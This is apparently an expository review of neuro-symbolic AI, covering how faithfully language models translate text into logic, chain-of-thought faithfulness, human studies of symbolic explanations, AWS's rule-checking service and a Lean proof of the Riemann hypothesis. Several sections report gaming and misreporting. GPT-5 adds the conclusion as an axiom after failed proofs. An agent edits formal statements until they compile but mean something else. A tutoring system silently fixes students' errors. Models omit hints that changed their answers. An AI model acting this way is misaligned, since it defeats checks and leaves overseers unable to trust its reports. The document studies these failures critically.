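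The researchers describe a trade-off between accuracy and faithfulness. They say models score higher because they fill gaps with unstated assumptions, whereas a solver uses only what the formulas contain. This is only partly convincing, because the correct labels follow strict logic, so adding an unjustified assumption should produce a wrong label. It seems more likely that many of the gains came from the model compensating for faulty formulas by going back to the meaning of the text. With DeepSeek, 21.5% of all examples were entailments that the solver labeled "neutral", which is what one would expect if the solver correctly followed formulas that had lost something from the contract.

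Using the solver did reduce unsupported claims. Claude wrongly labeled neutral examples as entailment in 20.3% of all cases with the simple prompt, 8.9% when reasoning over formulas and 3.9% with the solver. A lawyer who cares most about avoiding a false "yes" might therefore prefer the solver even if it is less accurate overall. Wang and colleagues suggest having the solver find the smallest set of assumptions that would change "neutral" to "entailment", so that a lawyer can decide whether to accept them.

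### Valid proofs from altered premises

A model can also change the premises until the proof works. Kim and colleagues looked for this in 303 logic problems that GPT-5 and DeepSeek-R1 translated into Lean, a language in which a computer checks every step of a proof. They found no systematic cheating when the models wrote the formalization and proof together. The models usually reported failure rather than forcing a proof, even when the prompt told them which answer to prove.

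The researchers then separated the two tasks. A model first wrote the axioms and the statement to prove, then had to prove the statement without changing either. Over three runs of each problem, GPT-5 added axioms in 105 cases that they analyzed. In 59 of them, the new axiom was the conclusion. These additions tended to follow failed attempts at a proof.

DeepSeek-R1 almost never changed the axioms in the second step, but it sometimes mistranslated them in the first. In one problem, the premise is that the United States won the most medals in Tokyo, and the question is whether it won the most at the last summer Olympics. A proper proof needs a rule connecting Tokyo to the last summer Olympics. GPT-5 translated the premise correctly, found no proof and added the conclusion as an axiom, although its final answer was still "uncertain". DeepSeek-R1 translated "in Tokyo" as "at the last Olympics",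 which made the premise identical to the conclusion. Its proof was valid and its answer was right, but its explanation left out the connection between Tokyo and the last Olympics, which was the only step that needed explaining.

Comparing the axioms before and after the proof catches GPT-5's additions, but not DeepSeek-R1's mistranslation, which was there from the start. A language model acting as judge also missed the mistranslation. Finding mistranslations requires comparing the formulas with the original text.

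### Round-trip checks

Syntax checks are far from sufficient. The survey *Toward Safe LLM Agents* (2026) reports that on Planetarium, a benchmark for writing planning problems in PDDL, earlier language models produced valid syntax more than 96% of the time but the right meaning only 24.8% to 34.2% of the time.

A popular way to check meaning without a reference answer is to translate the formula back. Amrollahi, Lopez and Barrett (2026), in *Faithful Autoformalization via Roundtrip Verification and Repair*, did this for 227 rules from Texas traffic and wildlife law:

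1. A language model translates the rule into a formula.
2. In a separate call, it translates the formula back into English without seeing the rule.
3. In another separate call, it translates that English into a second formula.
4. Z3 checks whether the two formulas are equivalent. If they are, the rule passes.

Between 45% and 67% of rules passed at first, depending on the model and the area of law. When a rule failed, a model tried to find and repair the faulty step, which raised the pass rate to between 79% and 86%.

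Passing is only moderate evidence that the formula is right. After repair, a separate language model compared each original rule with its back-translation and found that the meaning had changed for about 16% of rules that passed and 29% of those that failed. Because that model makes mistakes, one author judged 25 formulas without knowing which had passed. One of the 14 passing formulas had a wrong detail, as did three of the 11 failing ones, so most of the failing formulas were correct.

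The check also misses any omission that appears in both formulas, as Amrollahi and colleagues acknowledge. Suppose a rule requires drivers to stop for a school bus unless a barrier divides the road, and the first formula omits the exception. An accurate back-translation will omit it too, and an accurate third step will produce the same faulty formula. The rule then passes because the later translations were accurate. The check works as a warning sign only to the extent that rules that are hard to translate once are also hard to translate again.

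*FOL-Proof* (Clark and Katz, 2026) measured this weakness by making a single change to correct formulas, such as reversing an implication or dropping a condition. Clark and Katz tested several checks on simple sentences from the ProofWriter benchmark and on longer ones that they wrote to be difficult.

| Check | Simple: correct accepted | Simple: altered rejected | Long: correct accepted | Long: altered rejected |
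|---|---|---|---|---|
| Round trip | 90.3% | 22.0% | 0.9% | 98.8% |
| Qwen2.5-7B as judge | 80.1% | 97.8% | 98.8% | 49.9% |
| FOL-Proof | 100% | 100% | 100% | 100% |

On simple sentences, the round-trip check accepted 78% of the altered formulas, as expected from the school bus example. On long sentences, it rejected almost every formula, because the small models in the experiment could rarely reproduce even a correct one. With larger models, the check would probably accept more correct formulas, but more accurate translation would not help it catch errors in the first formula.

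FOL-Proof evaluates formulas without a language model. A hand-written grammar of English produces the possible logical readings of a sentence, and Z3 checks whether the proposed formula is equivalent to any of them. This handles ambiguous sentences well. For example, "Every student read a book" could mean one shared book or a different book for each student, and the program accepts a formula for either reading.

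FOL-Proof's main drawback is that it often gives no verdict. It abstained on 22% of ProofWriter's correct formulas. When Clark and Katz required it to approve every sentence in a problem before a solver could answer, all the answers were right, but the system answered only 25.5% of ProofWriter's questions. The grammar also needs a set of conversion rules for each type of text. Contracts would probably cause many more abstentions because they have long sentences and unstated assumptions.

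### Language models as judges

The remaining option is to use strong language models to check whether the formula matches the text. *Beyond Compilation* (Zhang, Gallardo Candela et al., 2026) tested this on 227 statements from university mathematics textbooks, which various systems translated into Lean. A translation counted as faithful if it compiled, meaning Lean accepted it as well-formed, and GPT-5.2 and Gemini 2.5 Pro both scored it at least 9 out of 10. On a random sample, this test agreed with the majority of three human reviewers in 54 of 59 cases.

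Every system produced translations that compiled but failed the test. The gap was largest for a GPT-5.2 agent that could search for definitions and read Lean's error messages. Of its translations, 87.2% compiled but only 57.7% passed. Human reviewers confirmed that 54 of its 67 rejected translations were real errors.

Error messages contributed to this gap. On average, access to them raised the share of translations that compiled by 49 percentage points, but 22 of those points were translations that failed the test of meaning. An agent that keeps editing until the error disappears can end up with a valid statement that means something else. *LeanSide* (2026), a system meant to find mistakes in students' proofs, had a similar problem. Experts judged that it had misrepresented 18 of 1,038 correct steps but 22 of 117 incorrect ones. In 12 cases, a student's small mistake prevented the Lean code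 from compiling, so the system fixed the mistake without reporting it.

Newer models make far fewer translation errors, which causes a different problem for the judges. GPT-5.2 accepted 83% of the translations by GPT-6 Astra and the same share of those by Claude Opus 5.5. It rejected 54 that compiled, and a review by two other language models classified only four of these as translation errors. (One of the reviewers was Claude Opus 5.5, so it was partly reviewing its own work. Both models may also have seen the textbooks in training.)

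As in medical screening, the share of rejections that are correct depends on how common errors are. Suppose a judge wrongly rejects 10% of good translations and wrongly accepts 10% of bad ones. Among 1,000 translations of which 300 are bad, it rejects 270 bad ones and 70 good ones, so 79% of its rejections are correct. If only 10 are bad, it rejects 9 bad ones and 99 good ones, and the share falls to 8%. As translation improves, people will spend more of their review time on false alarms unless the judges improve too.

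Mechanical tests can catch some errors with fewer false alarms. *Beyond LLM Judge* (2026) ran numerical tests on the same collection of textbook statements. None of the 76 flags from these tests were false alarms, compared with 25 of the 151 flags from a check of meaning. Many of the numerical flags were for mistakes in the original statements, including a false bound that a model had translated faithfully. Numerical tests apply only to claims that can be checked with numbers, which excludes most ordinary language.

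Users can also resolve ambiguities themselves. *Toward Safe LLM Agents* reports that translation into a logic for events over time was 86.1% accurate when the system asked users to do this and 44.4% when it did not.

### How often chain of thought leaves out the cause

Chain of thought is the main alternative to a program as an explanation, and researchers have tested its faithfulness more directly. The standard method adds a hint to a multiple-choice question, such as a remark that an expert favors option C. If the model switches to C, the hint probably caused the change, and a faithful chain of thought should mention the hint.

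In 2025, Chen and colleagues found that Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned the hint in only 25% of such cases and DeepSeek-R1 in 39%. In *Lie to Me*, Young (2026) repeated the test with 12 open-weight reasoning models. Each model answered 498 questions without a hint and again with each of six kinds of hint. The share of influenced answers in which the model acknowledged the hint ranged from 39.7% for Seed-1.6-Flash to 89.9% for DeepSeek-V3.2-Speciale, and depended more on how the model was trained than on its size.

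These rates depend on what counts as an acknowledgment. Three ways of classifying the same 10,276 influenced answers gave overall rates up to 12.9 percentage points apart. By a simple keyword count, the hint was acknowledged in about 87.5% of the reasoning traces but only about 28.6% of the final answers shown to users. Many companies withhold the full trace, so their users may see only the less informative final answer.

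Amonkar and colleagues measured whether a program computes its output, while Young measured whether a text mentions a known influence. The finding that only 9% of programs took something from the trace's answer therefore does not show that programs are more faithful. A program could actually compute its output from a constraint that the model wrote only because of a hint, and nothing in the code would reveal the hint.

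Programs have the practical advantage that people can test them. A reader can see that `print("13:30")` contains no reasoning, and can change a program's input and run it again. When a chain of thought omits something that influenced the answer, the text does not show the omission, so a reader has to suspect it before looking for it. However, Young notes that translating open-ended reasoning into symbolic form is not feasible, and chain of thought may be the only explanation available there.

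A fair comparison would add the same hints to problems that a model formalizes, then check whether the hints changed the constraints and whether a reader could tell. Neither Young nor Amonkar and colleagues ran this experiment.

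## Studies of how well people understand symbolic explanations

Researchers test whether people understand symbolic explanations by asking them to rate how clear an explanation is or by giving them a task, such as finding an error or predicting what the system will do. People often rate an explanation highly without doing any better at the task, so ratings alone are weak evidence that a system is interpretable.

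### Traces for training models and traces for readers

Bhambri, Biswas and Kambhampati (2025), in *Do Cognitively Interpretable Reasoning Traces Improve LLM Performance?*, asked whether the reasoning text that helps a model most is also the text that people find clearest. Their questions concerned which facts in a short passage about a person were true at the same time. They prepared four kinds of reasoning trace for these questions:

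- **R1 traces.** The chain of thought that DeepSeek-R1 wrote, kept only when its answer was right.
- **Summaries.** GPT-4o-mini's summary of the R1 trace, in under 100 words.
- **Explanations.** GPT-4o-mini's explanation of the answer, written after the fact from the R1 trace.
- **Correct traces.** Reasoning that an algorithm built by extracting the relevant facts from the passage.

The researchers fine-tuned four small models on each kind of trace: Llama models with 1 and 8 billion parameters, and Qwen3 models with 1.7 and 8 billion. They used 3,798 questions for training and 950 for testing. R1 traces produced the highest accuracy on every model except the larger Qwen3. The correct traces helped less than the summaries and explanations, and ranked near the bottom with the deliberately incorrect traces.

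The human study recruited 100 people online, 25 for each kind of trace. Each person read five questions with the model's answer and a trace, and rated statements about the trace from 1 (strongly disagree) to 5 (strongly agree). Afterwards they rated their workload from 1 to 5.

| Average rating | R1 traces | Summaries | Explanations | Correct traces |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Could follow each step | 3.46 | 4.54 | 4.28 | 4.84 |
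| No major gaps | 3.33 | 4.54 | 4.26 | 4.72 |
| Consistent with the facts given | 3.34 | 4.24 | 4.29 | 4.84 |
| Mental demand (lower is better) | 4.65 | 2.87 | 2.92 | 2.31 |
| Frustration (lower is better) | 4.58 | 2.04 | 2.42 | 2.42 |

The paper calls these figures medians, but 25 whole-number ratings cannot have a median of 4.65, so they are probably averages. The correct traces scored highest on all six statements about interpretability, including three not shown here. However, readers reported more effort with the correct traces (2.86) than with summaries (2.39) or explanations (2.17).

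People rated the traces used to train the models, not the text that the trained models wrote, so these results do not show that symbolic explanations reduce accuracy. In a solver system, the program computes the answer, so accuracy depends on the translation, not on how much a small model learns by imitating the program. The four kinds of trace also differed in length and content, so something other than readability may have made the correct ones less useful for training. The study does undermine the assumption that reasoning text which makes a model more accurate will also explain its answers well. It measured only how clear the traces seemed, because nobody had to find an error or predict an answer.

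### Clearer to readers but no more useful

*Improving LLM Interpretability with User-Centric Chain-of-Thought Reasoning* (Schröppel, 2026) measured both ratings and performance. The system under test tags each statement in a chain of thought as, for example, a fact, premise or partial result, and links it to the earlier statements it depends on. Eighty people recruited online checked a model's answers to four grade-school math problems, two of which the model had solved incorrectly.

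The 37 people who saw the tagged version gave it higher ratings than the 43 who saw an ordinary chain of thought gave theirs, both for ease of use (6.09 against 5.69 out of 7) and for usefulness (5.83 against 5.43). But they correctly judged only 62% of the answers, compared with 68% for the other group, a difference that could be due to chance. Only 13 of the 37 recognized any mistake, compared with 24 of the 43. The tagged traces were about three times as long, which Schröppel suggests may have offset their benefits.

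Alrabbaa, Borgwardt and colleagues, in *In the Head of the Beholder*, found a similar pattern with formal proofs. In their largest study, 173 people saw proofs as trees and as text, in static and interactive versions. The proofs used nonsense sentences, such as "Every woal is munted only with luxis that are kakes", so that people couldn't rely on prior knowledge. People ranked trees as easier to understand than text, but answered questions about them no more accurately. However, the average score was only 2.36 out of 12, so the test was unlikely to reveal which format is better. A follow-up with 108 people used simpler proofs and also found no advantage for trees, with an average score of 2.30 out of 6.

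Entailment trees are closer to ordinary language because they arrange English sentences in a symbolic structure. *Explaining Answers with Entailment Trees* (2021) introduced this format, in which each sentence is supposed to follow from the sentences below it. For *Entailer* (2022), six annotators compared such proofs with another system's text explanations for 100 questions. They judged that the conclusion clearly followed from the premises in over 70% of the proofs, compared with 34% of the text explanations. All 100 answers were correct, so the study did not test whether the proofs help people notice wrong answers.

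### Finding errors and correcting answers

Zhou, Nguyen and colleagues (2025), in *Improving Human Verification of LLM Reasoning through Interactive Explanation Interfaces*, directly tested how well people find errors. They randomly assigned 125 undergraduates to one of four explanation formats, and each student checked ten solutions to math problems. The program format had one calculation per line, and the graph format showed quantities as nodes and calculations as links between them.

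| Format | Solutions judged correctly | Wrong step identified |
|---|---|---|
| Plain text | 73.5% | 66.1% |
| Interactive text | 80.6% | 79.3% |
| Interactive program | 82.5% | 80.1% |
| Interactive graph | 85.6% | 85.2% |

Nine of the ten solutions were wrong, so a student who rejected everything would have scored 90% in the first column, more than any group's average. Finding the wrong step is harder to do by guessing. All three interactive formats beat plain text on that measure too, but they did not differ significantly from each other in judging solutions. Interactive text had most of the same aids as the program and the graph, including colored variables and a summary of the problem. The experiment is therefore good evidence for a better interface, but not for symbolic notation. (The paper gives identical overall test statistics for accuracy, error-finding and response time, which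 is almost certainly a copying mistake. The separate comparisons with plain text do not have this problem.)

Graphs might also help people reason about a question themselves. In *Could you give me a hint?*, Madaan, Rajagopal and colleagues (2021) had a language model generate graphs for questions about how new evidence affects a conclusion. For example, learning that Rob often hallucinates weakens the conclusion that he saw a pink elephant. People's accuracy on 510 questions rose from 50% to 69.8% when they saw a graph.

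The 50%, however, came from an earlier study, and the researchers had picked 255 of the 510 questions because the earlier judges got them wrong. Their figures imply that the new judges got 113 of those 255 right and 12 of the other 255 wrong. New judges would probably have corrected some of the earlier mistakes without graphs, so the experiment does not show how much the graphs helped.

In *Towards Teachable Reasoning Systems* (2022), people used entailment proofs to correct a system called TeachMe. In one exchange, TeachMe answers that a magnet can attract a penny because pennies are made of magnetic metal. The user replies that pennies are made of copper. TeachMe's next proof contains the false premise that magnets attract copper. When the user rejects that premise, TeachMe changes its answer. The system stores these corrections and retrieves them for later questions.

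Eight people from the researchers' own organization each corrected TeachMe on five questions, which took 19 minutes on average. Its accuracy on 26 related questions then rose from 38% to 55%. This shows that people can improve a language system while working with its proofs, but the study had no comparison group that worked without them. About 61% of the corrections supplied a new or missing fact and only 12% marked a fact as false, so users might have achieved much of the gain by typing in relevant facts without reading a proof.

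Database queries are another natural test, because many people who need data cannot read the query language SQL. For *Model-based Interactive Semantic Parsing* (2019), three graduate students with only basic SQL helped a system correct its queries, working through 100 examples for each of three query-writing models. Their help improved the queries from all three models. With one model, 63.3% of the queries were correct after the students helped, compared with 77.0% after a simulated user did, so simulations can overstate what real people will achieve. *Insights into Natural Language Database Query Errors* (2024) tested several tools for handling query errors with 26 people and found that the tools had limitations on complex tasks.

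### Explanations that increase trust in wrong answers

An explanation can also make people worse at spotting mistakes. In *Large Language Models Help Humans Verify Truthfulness* (2023), people who judged factual claims with the help of ChatGPT's explanations were right only 35% of the time when the explanation was wrong, compared with 49% without help and 54% when they saw only retrieved passages. *Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models* (Kim, Vaughan and colleagues, 2025) reports an experiment with 308 people in which explanations increased reliance on both correct and incorrect answers. People relied less on incorrect answers when the system gave sources or when its explanation contained inconsistencies.

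Both experiments used ordinary text. A solver's derivation from a mistranslated problem might be even more misleading, because it contains no inconsistencies for the reader to notice.

In *STL*, Siu, Leahy and Mann (2023) found that people approve formal rules too readily. They tested 62 people on rules for robots playing capture the flag, written in a logic that states what must be true at which times. Participants had to decide whether every plan that obeyed the rules would win, and they were right 45% of the time. Half of the rule sets were valid, so always answering "valid" would have scored about 50%. Participants often approved rules that allowed a loss, perhaps because they found one winning plan and stopped looking. Someone checking a formalization could make the same mistake by stopping after one example that works.

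*Beneficial and Harmful Explanatory Machine Learning* (2020) reports that teaching people simple games using logic rules learned by a program could improve or worsen their play. A follow-up, *Explanatory machine learning for sequential human teaching* (2022), found that people understood more when they learned concepts in order of increasing complexity.

### Experience, notation and length

Experience with logic gives people only limited help in understanding symbolic explanations. In the capture-the-flag study, people more familiar with formal methods scored somewhat higher (rank correlation 0.28), but the 13 most familiar were about equally confident whether they were right or wrong. Alrabbaa and colleagues interviewed 16 students who all knew some logic, and found that the more experienced students did not find tree proofs any easier relative to text than the less experienced ones did.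 Specialists also disagree about which proofs are clear. In *On the Eve of True Explainability for OWL Ontologies* (2022), ten people who often work with description logics compared two proofs. Six found the same proof easier, one found the other easier, and three saw no difference.

Siu and colleagues showed people their rules as formulas, as indented English and as decision trees. People preferred the English but were no more accurate with it, which suggests that the main difficulty was working out what the rules allowed. Siu and colleagues also reviewed 25 papers that called such rules interpretable, none of which had tested the claim on people other than the authors.

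Most of the evidence on length is about how hard explanations feel. The 16 students rated shorter proofs as easier, and participants in *When the Chain Breaks* (2026) complained that long, repetitive chains of thought were hard to check. Siu and colleagues found no significant effect of length on accuracy. However, their longest rules had only 49 symbols, while some machine-checked proofs run to many thousands of lines.

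Symbolic explanations may work better if they hide the notation and let people experiment. *Explorable Proofs* (Kambhamettu, Crichton and colleagues, 2026) links written proofs to versions in the formal language Lean. One theorem states that x² − 1 is never prime when x is a whole number greater than 2. A reader who sets x to 2 sees that the result, 3, is prime, and the interface marks the steps of the proof that fail. The values come from running the Lean proof, but the reader doesn't have to read any Lean.

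Sixteen computer science students used both this tool and a written proof with a chatbot, on different theorems. Their answers to comprehension questions averaged 2.59 out of 3 with the tool and 1.67 with the chatbot, but they were no better with the tool at putting the steps of a proof in order. This is the clearest evidence that a formal representation can improve measured understanding. However, the students were learning about correct proofs, some of which the researchers had to adjust, rather than checking a language system's answers.

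### The missing comparison

In *Humans Perceive Wrong Narratives from AI Reasoning Texts*, Levy, Elyoseph and Goldberg (2025) tested whether people reading ordinary chain of thought could tell which earlier sentence a later one depended on. They removed one sentence at a time from a model's reasoning and had the model write the later sentence again. Eighty people then tried to pick, from four candidates, the sentence whose removal had changed the result. They were right 29% of the time, compared with 25% for guessing, and people with a technical background did no better. In one example about running sprints, removing a remark about breaking the problem down changed the later sentence, but removing the sentence that gave the distances did not.

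People should do much better with a program because they can see which lines use which variables, but no one seems to have run an equivalent experiment with programs.

A literature search found only four experiments in which people used a program, graph, proof or database query to judge or correct a language system's answers: Zhou and colleagues' experiment, the TeachMe study and the two on database queries. The search may have missed others, particularly on database queries. It found none in which people used knowledge-graph paths this way, though people have rated such paths, as in Raman and colleagues' study of corrupted graphs.

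It also found no experiment that compared people shown a solver's program and derivation with people shown a chain of thought for the same questions. Such an experiment would need a third group who saw only the answers, and a realistic mix of right and wrong answers, with some of the wrong ones caused by mistranslations. Researchers could then count how often each group accepted right answers and rejected wrong ones.

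## What systems in use show about the dispute

People outside research laboratories already combine language models with formal logic, for instance to check a chatbot's answers to customers or to verify new mathematical proofs. These systems can show that a design works at full scale. They are weaker evidence of how much the logic contributes, because hardly anyone runs the same model on the same task without it.

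### Checking a chatbot against company rules

Amazon Web Services (AWS), Amazon's cloud computing business, has sold a service called Automated Reasoning checks since August 2025. It suits chatbots that answer questions about fixed rules, and it works like this:

1. A company uploads a document, such as an HR policy or its guidelines for approving transactions. The service translates the document into variables and logical rules, which AWS calls a policy.
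2. Staff test the policy on sample questions and answers, and correct the rules where the results are wrong.
3. They attach a version of the policy to a guardrail, a filter that checks what a language model writes.
4. When a customer asks something, the company's software sends the question and the model's answer to the guardrail, which translates them into the policy's variables and tests them against the rules.
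5. The software acts on the result, for example by holding back an answer that breaks a rule.

Suppose a school lets students hand in homework late if they have a doctor's note. The rule is

doctors_note → late_allowed

A chatbot tells a student, "You have a doctor's note, so you can hand it in late." In the policy's variables, doctors_note and late_allowed are both true. A solver can test the answer by checking whether the rule and the note can both hold when late_allowed is false. They cannot, so the answer follows from the rule and the note. If nobody had mentioned a note, late_allowed could be true or false, so the answer would be consistent with the rule but unproven.

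AWS's *What are Automated Reasoning checks in Amazon Bedrock Guardrails?* gives an example of how this can fail. A student uses a fake doctor's note to claim the right to submit late. If the policy has no variable for whether a note is fake, the service may accept the claim, because the solver receives the same two values as before and its proof is just as valid.

According to AWS's *How Automated Reasoning checks in Amazon Bedrock transform generative AI compliance*, the service reports which rule an answer breaks and why. The company's staff can also trace a rule to the passage it came from, a feature AWS announced in *Automated Reasoning policies now include references to the source document* (2026). This is a sensible response to the translation problem, since a reviewer can compare each formula with the original sentence. These explanations show why the guardrail rejected an answer,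 but the language model's reason for giving it stays hidden in its weights.

The service can also write the test questions itself, as AWS described in *Automated Reasoning checks now include natural language test Q&A generation* (2025). These questions save work, but like a round-trip check, they miss any misreading that appears in both the rule and the test.

### What the 99% figure covers

AWS advertises an accuracy of "up to 99%". In *Automated Reasoning checks is now available in Amazon Bedrock Guardrails* (2025), the company describes this as accuracy "at detecting correct responses". A later post, *Automated Reasoning policy refinement in Amazon Bedrock*, adds that the figure applies to "unambiguous translations from natural language to formal logic".

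That condition leaves out much of the risk, because solver systems make most of their mistakes in translation. If 80% of answers had an unambiguous translation, and the check were correct on 99% of those, it would be correct on 79% of all answers. The phrase "detecting correct responses" is also a problem, because a check that approved every answer would detect all the correct ones, and companies buy the service mainly to catch wrong ones.

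AWS contrasts its service with asking a second language model to judge the answer, since that model might just reply that it "looks right". The contrast is fair for the step from formulas to verdict, where a solver is more reliable. But both methods must first interpret ordinary language, and AWS's figure does not show which catches more errors overall. Finding out would require giving both checks the same mixture of right and wrong answers, then counting the wrong answers each one caught and the right ones it rejected.

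A search found no legal, medical or financial deployments with measured results. AWS's *Build verifiable explainability into financial services workflows with automated reasoning checks* (2025) explains the steps for a financial company but is not a study. The best figures for such documents still come from research on Texas law and non-disclosure agreements, where translation was the weak point.

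### The Lean proof of the Riemann hypothesis

The benefit of symbols is much easier to see in mathematics. On November 20, 2026, Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture about the distribution of prime numbers. He had worked on it for months with Claude, the company's model. The proof was 17 million lines of Lean in about 175,000 files, only one of which contained comments, as Jay (2026) reported in *刚刚，黎曼猜想证明代码暴砍了99.5%！只剩7.6万行*.

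The Lean and Mathlib communities certified the proof the next day in *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026). Mathlib is Lean's main library of formal mathematics, which human experts review. The certification followed four questions that the mathematician Kevin Buzzard had set out nine days earlier on the Xena blog, in *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026):

1. **Does the formal statement mean what it should?** Fermat's Last Theorem says that aⁿ + bⁿ = cⁿ has no solution in positive whole numbers when n is at least 3. Buzzard shows a Lean version that looks right but is false, because Lean's natural numbers include 0, and 0³ + 0³ = 0³. For the Riemann hypothesis, Mathlib already had a statement that experts had vetted.
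2. **Does the code compile?** Dozens of people reported that it did.
3. **Does it prove that exact statement?** Two independent tools compared the theorem in Alpöge's code with the one in Mathlib and found them identical.
4. **Is the proof valid?** Lean's own checker once had a bug that could have let a false proof through, so the communities also used several checkers written by other people. Two of these come with proofs that they cannot accept a false one, assuming the usual set theory.

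Sutherland's *Verification files for the Lean proof of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) reports that one independent checker accepted the whole proof in under 28 minutes. A person reading one line per second without stopping would need more than six months to finish it.

Proofs checked in Lean have an advantage over proofs in prose. Nobody had to trust Claude or read its 17 million lines, because people only had to understand the short statement at the end. On the day of Alpöge's announcement, a colleague posted Alessandro Masullo's 940-page draft proof of the Riemann Hypothesis, written in prose. Within hours, readers using AI models had reported problems in it, as Torres (2026) recounts in *A claimed proof of the Riemann Hypothesis, checked in Lean*.

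The advantage shrinks when the statement is long. Buzzard discusses a machine-checked proof of the classification of finite simple groups, whose statement depends on about 5,600 lines of definitions. Buzzard had not met anyone who claimed to have checked all the important ones carefully. When OpenAI released hundreds of AI-generated mathematics papers in October 2026, 290 of the theorems came with Lean code, but in about 38 cases the code did not state the paper's main theorem. A company's policy document is even harder to check, because every rule is a definition that somebody has to verify, and no community of experts has spent years doing so.

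It is less clear how much Lean helped Claude find the proof. Alpöge writes that the two of them "also formalized the arguments", which suggests that at least some of the ideas came before the code. A checker that rejects bad steps would be very useful in building an argument of this length, but nobody has reported what Claude achieved on the problem without one. Gary Marcus, one of the best-known advocates of neuro-symbolic AI, similarly wrote in *Brief remark on OpenAI's giant math drop* (2026) that outsiders could not tell whether the model behind OpenAI's papers had worked back and forth with Lean or had used it only to check finished proofs. More than half of those papers came with no Lean code. Three of them were later retracted over a sign error, but a single error is too little evidence for comparing papers with and without Lean code.

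### Knowing that it is true and knowing why

The Lean code contains every step of the argument, and each step follows from earlier ones by explicit rules. The code is a perfectly faithful explanation by the standard that advocates usually apply to solver systems. Yet days after the certification, Buzzard said, "we don't even know why the theorem is true" (quoted in McBurnett, 2026, *After the heroes*).

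Alpöge concedes that a written version would be "huge" and "unreadable", but still hopes to understand the argument and explain it properly. The announcement does include one idea that specialists can discuss. An older proof of a related theorem counts how many times a function is zero at the same point, and whole numbers have no obvious equivalent of this. Claude proposed imitating this count with a very long chain of operations called theta lifts. A number theorist would probably learn more from that short description than from any thousand lines of the code.

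Others have begun extracting an explanation from the code. Rubinstein's (2026) *Alpöge/Claude proof of the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis* is a 265-page draft guide in the style of ordinary number theory, written with the help of three AI systems. It reduces the hypothesis to 13 other hypotheses and proves none of them outright, so readers have to rely on the Lean code for those.

On November 25, Luke Sernau and colleagues at Anthropic, again working with Claude, released a version of about 76,000 lines. They had to rewrite the proof to reach that length. Volunteers had already tried deleting everything the final theorem did not use, but according to Jay, they could remove only about 8% of the code and the result never compiled. Most of the original was groundwork, including established theories that Mathlib lacked, and the final argument took up only 6.6%.

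Shorter code is not necessarily clearer. Sernau's team also released an edition for readers, with documentation and a guide to the structure, that has about 300,000 lines, four times as many as the compact version. But the rewriting shows an advantage of formal proofs over chain of thought. Rubinstein and others could run the compact version through six checkers and confirm that it proved exactly the same theorems. Someone who rewrites a chain of thought to make it clearer has no comparable way to confirm that the new text still supports the answer.

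In *AI's Riemann "proof" is an empty triumph* (2026), De Toffoli and Duede argue that a proof should be something people can share, follow and learn from, and that this one is not. Whether it deserves the word "proof" is partly a matter of definition, and the answer does not affect whether the hypothesis is true. But their complaint does apply to the interpretability claim, because a derivation can be complete, correct and open to inspection without giving experts an explanation they can use. The code also does not show why Claude tried the steps it did. The only evidence about that is Alpöge's recollection and whatever records Anthropic has kept.

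### Whether a model with tools is neuro-symbolic

Marcus claimed victory in the essay *How o3 and Grok 4 Accidentally Vindicated Neurosymbolic AI* (2025). He argued that reasoning models such as OpenAI's o3 and xAI's Grok 4 do better when they can write and run Python, that Python is a symbolic system, and that companies that had dismissed neuro-symbolic AI for years had therefore ended up building it. He has since denied that he sees the companies' use of such tools as a failure, and has called the coding agent Claude Code the biggest advance since the language model.

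Published replies to the essay *o3 and Grok 4 accidentally vindicate neurosymbolic AI* are scarce, and the most direct ones found were comments in an online discussion. One commenter called the essay "a surrender" and wrote that if a Python interpreter is enough, the major AI companies have been "winning" since 2022. Another replied that its whole point was that leaders in the field had denied any need for symbols. The charge of surrender is somewhat unfair, since Marcus wrote as early as 2018 that deep learning should be one tool among many and that nobody needed to abandon it. But the first commenter is right that few people now dispute that a language model does better with a computer than without one.

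Sutton, by contrast, objects to the approach itself. He told Nature that adding a hand-crafted symbolic element is "probably a mistake". As with solvers, his objection applies little to Marcus's example of a Python interpreter, because the interpreter is a general-purpose tool.

The proof of the Riemann Hypothesis restarted the dispute. In *Levent Alpöge has solved the Riemann Hypothesis with the help of Claude!* (2026), Marcus credits Alpöge's guidance, Lean, and the more than two million lines of mathematics people had contributed to Mathlib. Alpöge, who did the work, gives the model far more of the credit than Marcus does, writing that "Claude far outpaced me near the finish line".

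Both could be right, because a system can depend on several parts at once. In the *HyperLogic* experiments, the best and worst models with a code workspace were 35 points apart, so the choice of model mattered about as much as having the workspace. Credit is even harder to divide when symbolic tools also helped train the model. Marra and colleagues point out that developers use solvers and proof checkers to produce training signals, so a model that answers without tools may have gained some of its skill from them.

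Marcus also doubts that the achievement will carry over to fields such as medicine, because formal verification is "difficult to achieve elsewhere". This doubt is in tension with the earlier claim of vindication. If Lean was essential, the proof is a success for neuro-symbolic AI, but the same reasoning implies that neuro-symbolic AI will have trouble repeating it wherever people cannot state precisely what counts as a right answer. Amazon's service tries to define right answers precisely for company rules, and its example of the fake doctor's note shows the difficulty.

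### What each definition implies

Researchers disagree about which systems count as neuro-symbolic. Marra and colleagues use a broad definition that includes Google DeepMind's theorem prover AlphaProof and language models that work with Lean. Mättas, Järv and Tammet, in *A survey of neurosymbolic artificial intelligence*, aim for a stricter definition, which excludes ordinary tool use and document retrieval unless the model produces something formal, such as a query or a program, that explicit rules then run or check. This rules out web searches but seems to allow Python programs, so it still includes much of what Marcus had in mind, although Belle and Marcus do not settle whether Python counts. An even stricter definition, like that of Delvecchio and colleagues, would require a solver or a set of logical rules.

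If running code is enough to make a system neuro-symbolic, the performance claim is true for many problems that involve long searches or exact calculation, as the controlled tests with and without tools showed. Under that definition, the claim is also modest, because nearly every leading AI product now qualifies and the label no longer describes an alternative to mainstream language models. The results give no particular support to knowledge graphs, parse trees or hand-written rules.

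The interpretability claim does badly under the broad definition. A solver system's answer can depend only on the program z. A model that uses tools normally reads the program's output, S(z), and then writes the answer itself, so the answer comes from

p(y | x, z, S(z))

The question x is back in the model's context, so the answer need not depend on S(z). The model can misreport the output, ignore it, or run code only to confirm an answer it has already reached. A log of the code is still useful because people can rerun it, but it guarantees no more about the final step than chain of thought does.

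If a system must use a solver or logical rules to count as neuro-symbolic, less evidence supports the performance claim. The Riemann proof still counts, at least as a case where symbols made a result trustworthy. Amazon's service also counts, but no published comparison supports it. Many of the gains from Python do not count, and in the *HyperLogic* tests, Python produced larger gains than adding a solver library did.

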